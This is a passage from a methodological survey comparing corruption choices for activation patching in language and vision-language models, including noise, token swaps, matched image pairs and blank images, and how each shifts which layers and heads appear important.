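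Another comparison used a task whose mechanism researchers already partly understood. GPT-2 small reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had traced this ability to a set of attention heads, units that each copy information from some tokens to others. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer. They restored one head at a time, averaged over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the measure, they detected these heads:

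| Type of head | Role | Found with replacement | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | Copies a name to the output | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Negative Name Mover | Lowers the logit of that name | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-Inhibition | Steers Name Movers away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Duplicate Token | Signals that a name occurred before | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction | Signals the repetition by another route | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

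Each method found six of the 13 heads, but not the same six. The sets also differed when Zhang and Nanda used other measures.

With noise, one more head, in the first layer, appeared to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. On clean prompts, this head attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition, but noise removed most of that attention. Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise disrupts early layers most, since this head reads the noisy embedding directly.

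The choice of words to corrupt also mattered. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" but not the second "John" let nearly every combination of method and measure find all three Name Movers. With the logit difference, noise and replacement detected the same five heads. The two corruptions can therefore give the same results, at least when they are applied to the words that the relevant heads copy.

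Gaussian noise and token replacement again gave different results on a task where GPT-2 small reads that a war lasted from 1745 to "17" and must complete the second year with a later one. Replacing "45" with "01" produced a clear map that included several attention heads other researchers had found with more elaborate methods. Noise produced a map that highlighted mostly different heads and was not strongly concentrated anywhere.

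### Whether noise disrupts the model

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model out of distribution, so that in the corrupted run it lacks the key information and also processes the rest abnormally. As evidence, they report that on clean prompts the Name Mover heads gave an average of 58% of their attention to "Mary", the name they should copy. Token replacement preserved this pattern with the two names switched. Under noise, the heads gave 26% of their attention to "Mary" and 21% to the first "John".

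An intact mechanism might also split its attention between the names if it lacked information about which one occurred twice. In a more informative test, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the S-Inhibition heads, which largely determine what the Name Movers do. Under token replacement, this restored the full logit difference (1.04 on the normalised scale) and nearly normal attention. Under noise, the logit difference recovered to only 0.49 and the attention stayed abnormal. They suspect that noise also reaches the Name Movers through routes other than the S-Inhibition heads.

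They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory or overly inflated. For factual recall in particular, nobody has a correct map to compare the two results with. They recommend replacing tokens where possible, and using noise where no similar word of the right length exists.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used Gaussian noise in its main experiments, and in 6 of 10 cases the corrupted model produced repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English. The researchers worried that this made the gap between the clean and corrupted runs too wide and so inflated the normalised scores. They repeated the core measurements with neutral words in place of noise, and all their claims about the model's structure held.

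A wider gap between the clean and corrupted runs can raise or lower the score. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, 2 in the patched run and 0 in the corrupted run, for a score of 0.5. If noise lowers the corrupted value to −4 but the patched value stays at 2, the score rises to 6/8 = 0.75. If the patched value also falls by 4, the score drops to 2/8 = 0.25. The direction of the error depends on how much of the extra damage the restored component undoes.

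### One random factor for a whole image

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) applied noise corruption to BLIP, a vision-language model with three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into 577 vectors, called patch embeddings. A question encoder processes the question, using cross-attention to bring information from these vectors into the text tokens. A decoder then produces a one-word answer. Palit and colleagues used questions about colour, which BLIP answered correctly 80% of the time. It did far worse on questions about location and number, partly because its answers were in a different form from the expected ones.

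They corrupted the patch embeddings after the image encoder and before the question encoder. Although they describe this as adding noise, they drew a single random factor for each image and multiplied all 577 embeddings by it:

$$e'_j = \varepsilon\, e_j, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(1, \nu^2)$$

This rescales every patch embedding by the same factor, which preserves the relations between patches. Independent noise would change each patch differently. Dividing by the common factor would recover the original embeddings, unless the factor is zero.

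In the question encoder's cross-attention, each question token has a score for every patch, and its attention on a patch is proportional to the exponential of that score. The random factor multiplies all the scores. Suppose three patches have scores 2, 1 and 0, so the first gets 67% of the attention. With a factor of 5, it gets 99%. With a factor of −4, the third patch gets 98%. A large positive factor therefore concentrates attention on the patches that already received the most, while a negative one shifts it to those that normally receive little. The factor also multiplies the content that the model reads from the patches.

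To choose the noise strength ν, Palit and colleagues tested values from 0.1 to 30 on 200 questions, with ten runs each, and averaged the normalised patching effect over all layers and tokens for each value. The average mostly fell as ν grew, became negative for a few values, and changed little at the highest ones. They chose ν = 5 as a compromise, since too little damage makes restoration trivial and too much makes it impossible. At this setting, the factor is negative in about 42% of draws and between 0.5 and 1.5 in about 8%, so the type of damage differs greatly from draw to draw.

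Patching had little effect except in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process language and vision separately until the final layers, or that the final layers may override earlier ones that still matter a little.

The design of the experiment favours the second reading. In GPT-2, the noise enters once, before the first layer. In BLIP, later layers of the question encoder can draw on the corrupted image again after the experimenter restores an earlier state. The restored information may therefore be lost before it reaches the output, and a late peak would then appear even if the model used the image throughout.

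Palit and colleagues could not explain why performance did not fall steadily with increasing ν. The rescaling may be one reason. Once the factor is large, increasing it further hardly changes which patch gets the attention, and the transformer's normalisation steps remove much of the difference in size. The result then depends mainly on the factor's sign, which is almost equally likely to be positive or negative for any large ν. This might explain the flat part of the curve, but nobody has tested it. The curve's irregularities might also come from the normalised score, whose denominator is close to zero whenever the rescaled image still leads to the correct answer.

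*Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the choice of corruption can still change where an effect appears in these models. It adds that a later method, NOTICE, replaces the noise with structured corruptions such as matched image pairs.

### Noise on every visual token

Gaussian noise of three standard deviations is still in use. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) applies it to the language models Llama, Mistral and Pythia, and *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* applies it to the VLMs Qwen3-VL, LLaVA, Llama-3.2-Vision and two sizes of InternVL3.

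The latter study concerns object hallucination, in which a VLM reports an object that is not in the picture. It uses 1,000 yes-or-no questions per model, with absent objects that often occur alongside the ones shown. The researchers add independent noise to all visual tokens, the vectors through which the image enters the language model. They set σ for each image from its visual tokens. They then restore one attention or MLP sublayer at a time and measure the logit difference.

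For each sublayer, they compare the normalised effect on questions the model answered correctly with the effect on questions where it hallucinated. They call the sublayers with a clearly larger effect on correct answers the grounding pathway, and those with a larger effect during hallucination the hallucination pathway. Each model had between 26 and 48 such sublayers. Hallucination components were mostly in early layers and at the two ends of the network, and grounding components were mostly in the middle and later layers.

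In the study's most prominent finding, restoring grounding components moved the output towards the truth when the model had answered correctly (average effects between +0.13 and +1.59) but away from it when the model had hallucinated (between −1.08 and −0.07). The choice of clean run explains part of this change of sign, because on a hallucinated question the clean run itself gives the wrong answer. Restoring any activation that carries the model's decision should therefore push the output towards that answer.

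An experiment that needs no corrupted run gives better evidence for the hallucination pathway. The researchers reduced the output of the pathway's components to a half or a quarter during normal use and tested the models on 400 new questions. Hallucinations fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. In LLaVA, they had to limit this to the ten strongest of 30 components, because suppressing all 30 lowered accuracy by nine points. Suppressing the same number of random components did not systematically reduce hallucinations in the three models they tested.

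This confirms that the selected components influence hallucination, but a different kind of corruption might have led to a different selection, and the study does not repeat the search with one. Its remaining checks vary the threshold for including a component and decode the answer from intermediate layers. The decoding supported the pathway labels in four of the five models.

The noise reduced accuracy to chance, so the models could no longer use the image. But a model that always answers "no" also scores 50%, so checking accuracy alone would not distinguish a fixed preference for one answer from a neutral loss of information. When the team switched off the grounding pathway completely, four of the five models always answered "no". *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar failure caused by noise itself, in a classifier of particle collisions.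 At every strength tested, noise made the classifier confident in one class, and the denominator of the normalised score had the opposite sign from the one it had under more realistic corruptions.

### How much noise to add

Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hallucinations Live*, calibrate the noise separately for each of the 25 models they study, many of which replace each image patch with the closest entry in a learned codebook. The length of the visual embeddings varies by more than a factor of ten across these models, so the same absolute amount of noise could overwhelm one and barely affect another. For each model, they choose the noise strength that brings the average cosine similarity between clean and noisy embeddings closest to 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

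The three-sigma rule also adapts to the scale of the embeddings, and a short calculation allows a comparison. If the numbers in a long embedding average about zero, adding independent noise of k standard deviations gives a similarity of roughly

$$\cos(e, e + \varepsilon) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + k^2}}$$

For k = 3 this is 0.32, and reaching 0.5 takes a k of about 1.7, so the three-sigma noise is considerably stronger than the calibrated noise. Hegde and colleagues set the strength from the embeddings alone. Palit and colleagues chose theirs by looking at the patching effects, so their choice could more easily shape the result.

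Hegde and colleagues also use more than one corruption. Of their 500 input pairs, 200 use noise and 300 swap in the embeddings of another image. The two sets come from different collections of questions, so they do not allow a direct comparison of noise with swapping. In a separate test, the researchers varied the corruption and measured how far each layer's activations moved from their clean values. Dropping visual tokens produced the same early peak as noise. Shuffling their order produced almost no change inside the models, even though it altered the input vectors more than any other corruption tested. The size of a change to the input is therefore a poor guide to how much information it removes, as with the maximum-distance baseline. This test measures only how far activations move, so another corruption could still change the patching effects.

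### Noise in the pixels

In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) added noise to the picture itself, using 500 photographs and two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. They asked each model whether an object that was in the photograph was present, then measured how much of the lost probability of "yes" returned when they restored each component. Restoring attention at the last token of the prompt had a strong effect in the middle layers, around layer 15 of 32. The effect in BLIP peaked late, but the models, components and corruptions all differ too, so the comparison cannot isolate the role of the noise.

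Noise in the pixels passes through the image encoder before it reaches the language model. The encoder can average some of it away, because independent noise largely cancels over a group of pixels, as it does in a uniform noise baseline. Large shapes may therefore survive noise that looks severe to a person. Noise added directly to the embeddings bypasses the encoder and affects every visual token at full strength.

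With pixel noise, the language model still receives vectors that its encoder produces for an actual image, although a grainy one that may be unlike the training photographs. Embedding noise may give it vectors that no image could produce. Pixel noise is harder to calibrate, since the same amount can change one encoder's output far more than another's.

Where the noise is added also limits which components an experimenter can study. Embedding noise enters after the image encoder has processed the clean image, so the encoder's activations are identical in the clean and corrupted runs. Restoring any of them has zero patching effect, however important it is. *Where To Look?* (2026) therefore adds Gaussian noise to the image so that it can patch inside the image encoder. It measures how much of the similarity between an image and a text each layer and token restores. Some scores fall below 0 or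 above 1, because a restored activation can push the similarity below its corrupted value or above its clean one.

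## Matched image pairs as the corrupted run

Token replacement gives a language model an ordinary sentence as its corrupted input. The closest equivalent for an image is a second image of much the same scene with one thing changed. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2024) introduced the NOTICE method, which uses such matched image pairs instead of noise.

### A puppy and a goat

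In one example, the clean image shows a puppy lying on grass and the corrupted image shows a goat lying on grass. Both runs use the same question, which offers "puppy" and "goat" as answers. The experimenter patches one activation at a time, such as the output of one MLP at the word "puppy", from the puppy run into the goat run and checks whether the probability of the answer "puppy" rises.

The pairs come from three labelled image collections. The last two columns show how often each model answered correctly:

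| Dataset | What differs within a pair | Example | BLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | Subject, verb or object | Puppy or goat on grass | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| MIT-States | State of an object | Modern or ancient building | 44.6% | 67.8% |
| Facial Expressions | Emotion | Happy or angry face | 66.1% | 79.3% |

Golovanevsky and colleagues used 500 items per task and put the correct answer first in half of them, in case a model is biased towards one position. They also chose answers that differed clearly in meaning. For buildings and other objects, they never paired near-synonyms such as "huge" and "large", and for faces they paired emotions from opposing groups.

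Few image collections have labels this detailed, so they also made pairs with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They masked part of a clean photograph and had the generator fill the gap from a text description, for example to turn a man sitting on sand into a man sitting on a chair. The results were better when the description used simple words, such as "grass" instead of "meadow". The generator sometimes added flaws such as extra fingers.

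### Pairs against noise on BLIP

On BLIP, Golovanevsky and colleagues compared the image pairs with the noise corruption used by Palit and colleagues. Noise highlighted only the last MLP layers, whereas the photograph pairs highlighted the middle layers. Pairs made with Stable Diffusion gave a map much like that from the photograph pairs. The team also kept the image unchanged and replaced both answer options in the question with two from another item, which is a form of symmetric token replacement. These text swaps gave similar patterns but emphasised somewhat earlier layers.

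The comparison shows that the choice of corrupted run can change which layers appear to matter. It is weaker evidence that the pairs identify the right layers, since nobody knows which layers of BLIP actually matter. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that the middle layers are plausible because earlier studies of transformers also found them important, citing Meng and colleagues. But Meng and colleagues found their middle-layer peak with Gaussian noise, and the peak hardly stood out when Zhang and Nanda replaced words instead. So part of the support for the image pairs comes from results obtained with Gaussian noise, the kind of corruption the pairs are meant to replace.

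The agreement with text swaps is better evidence because those swaps change a different input. However, the paper doesn't quantify how similar the maps are. It also doesn't test the middle MLPs without a corrupted run, for example by weakening them and checking whether BLIP still answers correctly.

If NOTICE follows Palit and colleagues in rescaling the whole image by one random factor, the result may also not hold for independent noise on each embedding. The comparison still helps explain BLIP's late peak under noise. BLIP's later layers can re-read both a noised image and a goat image, but the matched pairs highlighted the middle layers. Re-reading alone is therefore not enough to produce a late peak, although re-reading a rescaled image may do more damage each time than re-reading a goat image.

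Two photographs of animals on grass also differ in the grass, the light and the position of the animal. Golovanevsky and colleagues reply that image encoders recognise objects against many backgrounds, so only the labelled content needs to match. But an encoder can recognise an object against two backgrounds and still have different activations, and patching transfers whatever differs between the two runs. The Stable Diffusion pairs address this worry better, because the generator leaves more of the original scene in place and the maps still looked alike.

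BLIP scored 16.1% on SVO-Probes, which is low for a choice between two answers. An answer counted only if it matched the expected one exactly, including capitalisation and verb form, so some of the answers marked wrong were probably right in substance. Golovanevsky and colleagues patched only items that BLIP had answered correctly. This makes sense because a wrong clean run has no correct answer to restore, but their maps describe this subset and may not show how BLIP handles the many items it failed.

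They also looked for attention heads whose effect was at least two standard deviations above average in every task. In BLIP, one head met this condition for both image and text swaps, one only for image swaps and one only for text swaps. So the heads found can differ even between two natural-looking corruptions. The largest effects in BLIP were about three times as large for image swaps as for text swaps, which they took as a sign that BLIP relies more on the image. But they did not divide by the total effect, so the image swaps may simply have changed the output more.

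The position of the patch also mattered. In LLaVA, restoring heads at the correct answer's token had an average effect of at most 0.016 on the logit difference. At "Assistant:", just before the model's answer, some heads had an average effect as high as 0.4. A matched pair can therefore give a nearly empty map if the experimenter patches at the wrong token.

### Editing one region of the image

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, object that the images in NOTICE's pairs can differ unintentionally in the background or the main object, whether they come from a photo collection or a generator. *V-SEAM* edits only the region the question is about, with separate edits for objects, attributes such as colour, and relations between objects.

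Their questions and images come from GQA, a large collection with detailed labels. A language model, GPT-4o, rewrites a question with one change, such as replacing "red" with "green". A segmentation tool then outlines the relevant object, and an editing tool repaints it to fit the new question. The researchers checked the results by hand and discarded about 10% of the edits because they failed or changed something outside the outlined region.

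They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly on the original image and incorrectly on the edited one. NOTICE states only the first condition. The second guarantees that the edit changes the model's answer, but it also excludes every case where the model ignores the edit.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, Wang and colleagues restored the tokens affected by the edit and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. The effect was mostly in layers 5 to 10 for objects and layers 9 to 15 for attributes and relations. A pair that changes an object can therefore highlight different layers from one that changes a colour, so a single type of pair doesn't show where a model processes images in general. Unlike the logit difference, the correct answer's logit also rises when a component raises the logits of all answers.

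*V-SEAM* scores each attention head by replacing its output with the average output of the other heads in the same layer and measuring the change in the correct answer's probability. This average is also a reference, but it is an activation, not an image. Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones improved accuracy on three benchmarks. This result supports the choice of heads but does not test the edited images, which were not used to make that choice.

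In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) mark the edited region. They study questions whose safety depends on the picture, such as "Can I swim here now?" or whether a food is all right to serve to someone with a peanut allergy. Their dataset has 60 image-edit pairs, which change the picture but keep the question, and 57 prompt-edit pairs, which change one word or number in the prompt. One prompt edit changes "Can I stand behind the railing?" to "Can I stand beyond the railing?", with a picture of a railing at the edge of a drop.

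It is hard to change only one thing in an image. The editing software altered pixels outside the marked region in 46 of the 60 pairs. Even a perfect edit would affect how the model represents other parts of the picture, because the image encoder mixes information between them.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues asked three VLMs whether each combination of picture and question was safe, and kept only the pairs where a model judged both versions correctly. This left 26 to 36 prompt pairs and 15 to 25 image pairs per model. They patched in both directions, from the safe run into the unsafe run and the reverse. With noise, the two directions would not be symmetric, because a noisy run has no correct answer of its own.

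Restoring the changed word or the edited region had a large effect in early layers and almost none later. For image edits, the early effect was usually incomplete, which one would expect if information about the edit had already spread beyond the region. The last token of the input showed the opposite pattern. The researchers recorded the first layer at which restoring the last token recovered more than half of the difference in the safety verdict, on average:

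| Model | Number of layers | Prompt edits | Image edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 26 |

The transition was often sharp. With image edits in Gemma, recovery rose from 0.394 to 0.903 in a single layer. Patching in the other direction moved the crossing by at most two layers.

Some of this pattern is guaranteed because the model computes its answer from the last token's final state, so fully restoring that state must restore the answer, whatever the corruption. The informative part is where recovery rises, which hardly depended on whether the picture or the prompt had changed. But the two sets used different instructions and image sources, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the edit type. The study also doesn't compare its edits with noise or unmatched images.

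### Changing only the prompt

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* uses the same image in both runs, so only the prompt differs. The image shows an object in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. One prompt asks what colour the strawberry is here, and the other asks what colour a strawberry usually is. Patching between these runs at the last token identifies components that help determine whether the model answers from the picture or from memory.

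The study used 467 recoloured objects and five models from three families. It kept only the objects for which a model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 per model. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of attention heads stood out. Switching off the heads that promoted the restored answer changed between 68% and 96% of the memory-based answers to the competing colour, but at most 7.5% of the picture-based answers.

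They also tried a different contrast, which keeps the prompt fixed and compares the recoloured image with the original. Again, the answer formed in the second half of each network, and 61% of the heads selected this way had also stood out when the prompt changed. But switching off the promoting heads from each contrast had very different effects. Each entry gives the share of answers from memory that changed, followed by the share of answers from the picture:

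| Model | Heads found by changing the prompt | Heads found by changing the image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9% / 1.4% | 1.4% / 40.6% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4% / 2.4% | 0.5% / 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% / 7.5% | 3.8% / 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% / 0.8% | 35.7% / 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% / 1.7% | 25.7% / 1.8% |

In the first three models, the two sets of heads have nearly opposite roles. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* treats the second contrast as a robustness check and concludes that answers from the picture are harder to disrupt in both cases. That is a fair reading of the largest effects, but the table shows that sets with a 61% overlap can still differ greatly in function. A researcher who changed only the image would have found heads that matter mainly for reading the colour, and might have missed the ones needed for answers from memory.

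The choice of dataset seems to matter less. On a second collection of odd images, including a cube-shaped watermelon, the researchers again changed only the prompt and recovered 66 of the 74 promoting heads across the five models. They suggest pairing each prompt with each image, which would show whether a head responds specifically to the conflict between prompt and image.

### Random pairs and missing objects

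Some studies match their inputs much more loosely. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, ask whether VLMs use the same components for a task when the information comes as a picture and when it comes as text. For each prompt, they choose the corrupted prompt at random from those with a different answer. They don't report trying any other kind of reference.

They test three models on five tasks: counting objects, arithmetic, naming the colour of an object by its position, recalling facts about people and landmarks, and judging the mood of a scene. To score thousands of components at once, they estimate the patching effects with a version of integrated gradients. They then look for a circuit, the smallest set of high-scoring components that reproduces at least 80% of the model's performance when all other components take their values from the corrupted run.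 The picture and text circuits share only 18% of their components on average.

How closely a random pair matches depends on the task. Two arithmetic images both show black figures on a white background, so they differ in little besides the sum. Two counting images can differ in every object and in the whole layout. In all three models, arithmetic had the smallest picture circuit, at 3% to 7% of components, compared with 7% to 20% for the other tasks. This may be because the arithmetic images contain little irrelevant variation, though arithmetic may also need fewer components.

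The same uncertainty affects the comparison between pictures and text. On average, the picture circuits contained 15% of the components, while the text circuits contained 7%. Nikankin and colleagues attribute the gap to images having more tokens. But random images probably differ from each other in more irrelevant ways than short, templated texts do, and some components may have scored highly because they process those differences. Repeating the picture tasks with matched pairs would help separate the two explanations.

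Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, instead remove the object from the image. They study one vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs and another, OpenCLIP, that matches images to text descriptions. For a photograph of a zebra, the corrupted image comes from a dataset whose makers cut out the object and filled the hole with plausible background. The result still looks natural, and it comes closer to representing a missing feature than a picture of another animal does.

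They use these images to find the connections between components that matter for a class. They start with all connections and replace the value of one at a time with its value from the corrupted run. If the class's logit difference hardly changes, they remove that connection permanently. Another task involves typographic attacks, which add misleading text to an image so that the model names the wrong class. For this task they use the natural pair, the same image with and without the text.

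### What both images have in common

With matched pairs, a component that responds in the same way to a puppy and a goat has a patching effect of zero, however much the model relies on it.

Take an invented model whose output for "puppy" is the sum of two components. One has the value 1 for any animal and 0 otherwise, and the other has the value 1 for a dog and 0 otherwise. The output is 2 for a puppy on grass, 1 for a goat on grass and 0 for empty grass. The normalised patching effects are:

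| Corrupted image | Output on it | Animal component | Dog component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goat on grass | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty grass | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the goat image is the corrupted run, the dog component gets all the credit, although half of the output for the puppy comes from the animal component. This correctly explains why the model prefers "puppy" for one image and not the other, just as an opposite-class baseline explains the difference between two tissue slides. It does not mean that the model recognises puppies without detecting animals. If general animal detection raises the "puppy" and "goat" logits equally, measuring the difference between them would hide it even more thoroughly.

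In a real VLM, the puppy and the goat have different shapes and positions, so a general animal detector may get a small score rather than zero. More components score zero when the two images match more closely. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues change one word in a prompt that follows the image, every activation before that word is identical in both runs, so they skip those positions, including all the image tokens. Their prompt edits therefore cannot show how the language model processes the picture before it reaches the changed word, even if the verdict depends heavily on that processing.

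Removing the object gives credit to components that detect animals in general, but it can miss components that detect the background. If a classifier recognises zebras partly by the surrounding savanna, removing the zebra leaves that cue in place. Components that respond only to the savanna then score close to zero, and the circuit can leave them out. Picard and colleagues worried that an image generator would restore the snow behind a missing husky, whereas removing only the object keeps the background in both images.

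Checking that a circuit works on its own doesn't reveal such omissions. Nikankin et al. and Żukowska et al. both set the components outside the circuit to their values from a corrupted run. A component with the same value in the clean and corrupted runs therefore still contributes as normal, even when the circuit excludes it. This resembles a deletion test that uses the same image as the attribution baseline and the fill for deleted pixels.

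Patching from two different corrupted images can reveal some of what a single pair does not show. In the invented model, the dog component scores when the corrupted image shows either the goat or the empty grass, while the animal component scores only when it shows the empty grass. A researcher who runs both comparisons can tell that one component responds to animals in general and the other to dogs.

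## Black, white and random-pixel images as the corrupted input

Matched pairs take work to build, and each pair tests only what differs between its two images. A black, white or random-pixel image can replace any photograph, whatever the experiment is testing, but it is probably unlike any image the model was trained on.

### Restoring the question tokens

In many VLMs, the image tokens come before the question tokens, and the model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt. That token can attend to the image tokens directly, or to question tokens that have already picked up information from the image. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) used patching to find out which route Qwen3-VL-4B uses. They tested recognition ("What is the person holding?"), relations between two objects, and localization (where in the image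 an object is).

The experiment used pairs of images with the same question but different answers. The model was run on one image, with the vectors at the question tokens replaced in every layer by those from its run on the other image. The image tokens then supported one answer and the question tokens the other.

Next, they gave the model an image of uniformly random pixels and restored the question tokens from the run on the original photograph. The model can now answer correctly only if the question tokens carry enough information about the photograph. They repeated this test with a black and a white image. The results for natural photographs were:

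| Task | Second image: answer follows the question tokens | Random pixels: correct answer | Black: correct answer | White: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 3.3% | 81.9% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Relations | 91.4% | 94.9% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Localization | 89.9% | 95.8% | 96.7% | 96.1% |

The largest difference is in the recognition row. The question tokens determined the answer in only two of 61 pairs when the reference was a second photograph, but the same kind of patch produced the right answer most of the time when the reference was an empty image. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model normally recognises objects directly from the image tokens, and that the question tokens hold a backup copy of the information.

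The model could produce these results by combining information from the image and question tokens in the same way every time, although it has been described as rerouting when the direct route fails. Suppose the image tokens add 2 to the logit of the object they represent, and the question tokens add 1. If the image tokens represent a dog and the question tokens' activations come from a run on a photograph of a cat, "dog" gets 2 and "cat" gets 1, so the model answers "dog". If the image is black and its tokens add nothing, "cat" still gets 1 and "dog" gets 0, so the model answers "cat".

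### The ten-point gap

Salazar and colleagues describe recovery as robust to the choice of corruption. This is true of their main claim, that the question tokens usually contain enough information to answer, since it held for all three images and all three tasks. On relations and localization, the figures also differ by less than a point across the images.

The gap in recognition, however, is almost ten points. The test used 144 photographs, so the model was right on 118 with noise and 132 with either black or white. It failed on 26 with noise and 12 with either plain colour, so a researcher who used only noise would have counted more than twice as many failures. If the two figures came from separate samples, chance would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. The photographs were the same, so comparing the results photograph by photograph would be a better test.

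One possible explanation is that the random pixels remove the object but also add support for another answer. In the example with the cat and the dog, suppose the tokens of a noise image add 1.5 to the logit of "kite". The model then answers "kite", although the question tokens still support "cat". This would be a form of missingness bias, because the model would be responding to the replacement itself. The bias should matter most when the last token normally gets information directly from the image tokens, which for natural photographs happens in recognition tasks.

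Another result fits this explanation. When the prompt listed the possible answers, recognition relied more on the question tokens, and recovery with noise rose from 81.9% to 99.3%. But listing the answers also makes the task easier, so this result doesn't confirm the explanation. On simple drawings of coloured shapes, recovery was 100% with all three images, perhaps because the task was too easy for any interference to show.

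The coloured shapes also show how abnormal a noise run can be. When asked where a shape was, the model answered "now" on all 400 noise images. After Salazar and colleagues restored the question tokens, it answered "center" in 399 cases, although the shape was always at the top, bottom, left or right. How well the patch seemed to work depended on the measure. Among the four position words, the correct one always ranked first, so accuracy was 100%. But the normalised patching effect, which the researchers calculate from the probability of the correct word among all words, was only 0.08.

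### Grey, noise and shuffled images in PaliGemma 2

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) also compare references in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. They study features inside the VLM PaliGemma 2, where a feature is a direction in the model's activations that ideally stands for one concept. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large set. They select features related to spatial relations, unsafe content and reading text in images.

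To check that these features respond to the image, they kept the text fixed and replaced the image with another one from the same evaluation set, a solid grey one or uniformly random pixels. They used 300 samples per feature and measured how much its average activation changed:

| Features | Shuffled images | Grey | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
| Unsafe content | −4.2% | −21.8% | −8.6% |
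| Reading text | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

Batra and colleagues write that the grey image is the most disruptive throughout, but in their table noise has a larger effect than grey on the spatial features. Swapping those two numbers would make the table match the text, so either the table or the text may contain an error.

Some conclusions hold either way. Every replacement lowered every group's average activation, so the features depend on the image. The text-reading features depend on it most under all three references. Another image from the same set always has the smallest effect, which Batra and colleagues expected because the new image often contains some of the same property. For example, replacing one unsafe image with another may leave an unsafe-content feature almost as active as before.

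The order of the other two groups depends on the corrupted image. With the grey image, the unsafe-content features seem to depend on the image more than the spatial features do, but with shuffled images they seem to depend on it less. This reversal remains even if the two doubtful numbers are swapped.

The table shows how the reference image affects the features' activations, but not how it would change their patching effects. The experiment isn't activation patching, because it copies no activations between runs and doesn't measure the model's answer. A feature that loses a third of its activation can affect the answer less than one that loses very little.

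For a gradient-based approximation of patching, Batra and colleagues replace every image token, where it enters the language model, with the average image token from 256 other examples. They say this preserves the statistics of image tokens. It preserves their average but removes all the variation between positions that a real photograph would have. This is the equivalent of a mean-colour baseline for embeddings instead of pixels.

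### Blocking attention to the image

A researcher can also avoid choosing a replacement by keeping the image and blocking the text's access to it. *Staying VIGILant* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in VIGIL, a training method meant to stop VLMs from giving habitual answers without using the image. During training, VIGIL compares the model's confidence in an answer with and without access to the image, and penalises the model for staying confident without the image.

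The comparison needs a "blind" version of the model. Xiao and colleagues process the original image as usual, then mask the attention from text tokens to image tokens in every layer of the language model. This method changes no pixels, so nobody has to decide which pixel values represent missing content. Dropping tokens from a vision transformer also avoids that decision.

They also trained versions in which the blind run used an altered image, and tested each version on questions about objects that may or may not be in a photograph. The score was 84.7 with black images, 85.6 with blurred images, 85.9 with shuffled images and 86.9 with blocked attention. They suggest that black images gave the lowest score because corrupting the image takes the model out of distribution.

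That is plausible, but these scores were taken after training, so they measure how useful each blind run is as a teaching signal, not how well it represents a missing image. A model could also satisfy the penalty by learning to be unsure whenever the image is black, without using photographs any more than before. The four versions differ by at most 2.2 points, and all of them scored above the 82.8 that ordinary preference training reached on models with 7 billion parameters.

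Blocking attention causes a different abnormality. A token's attention weights are normalised to add up to 1, so when the mask removes some of them before normalisation, the others grow. Suppose a question token gives 60% of its attention to the image and 40% to the text. With the image blocked, the text gets 100%, and each of its weights becomes 2.5 times as large. The token then takes in far more of the text than usual, which changes the input to later layers.

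Salazar and colleagues also blocked attention, and one of their results suggests that this can matter. They report that LLaVA-1.5-7B broadly follows Qwen's pattern, in which recognition uses the direct route. But when they stopped LLaVA's question tokens from attending to the image, its accuracy at naming shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as without an image, even though the last token could still attend to the image tokens directly. Perhaps the blocked question tokens were too abnormal for the model to interpret the question, or LLaVA relies on them more than the patching suggests.

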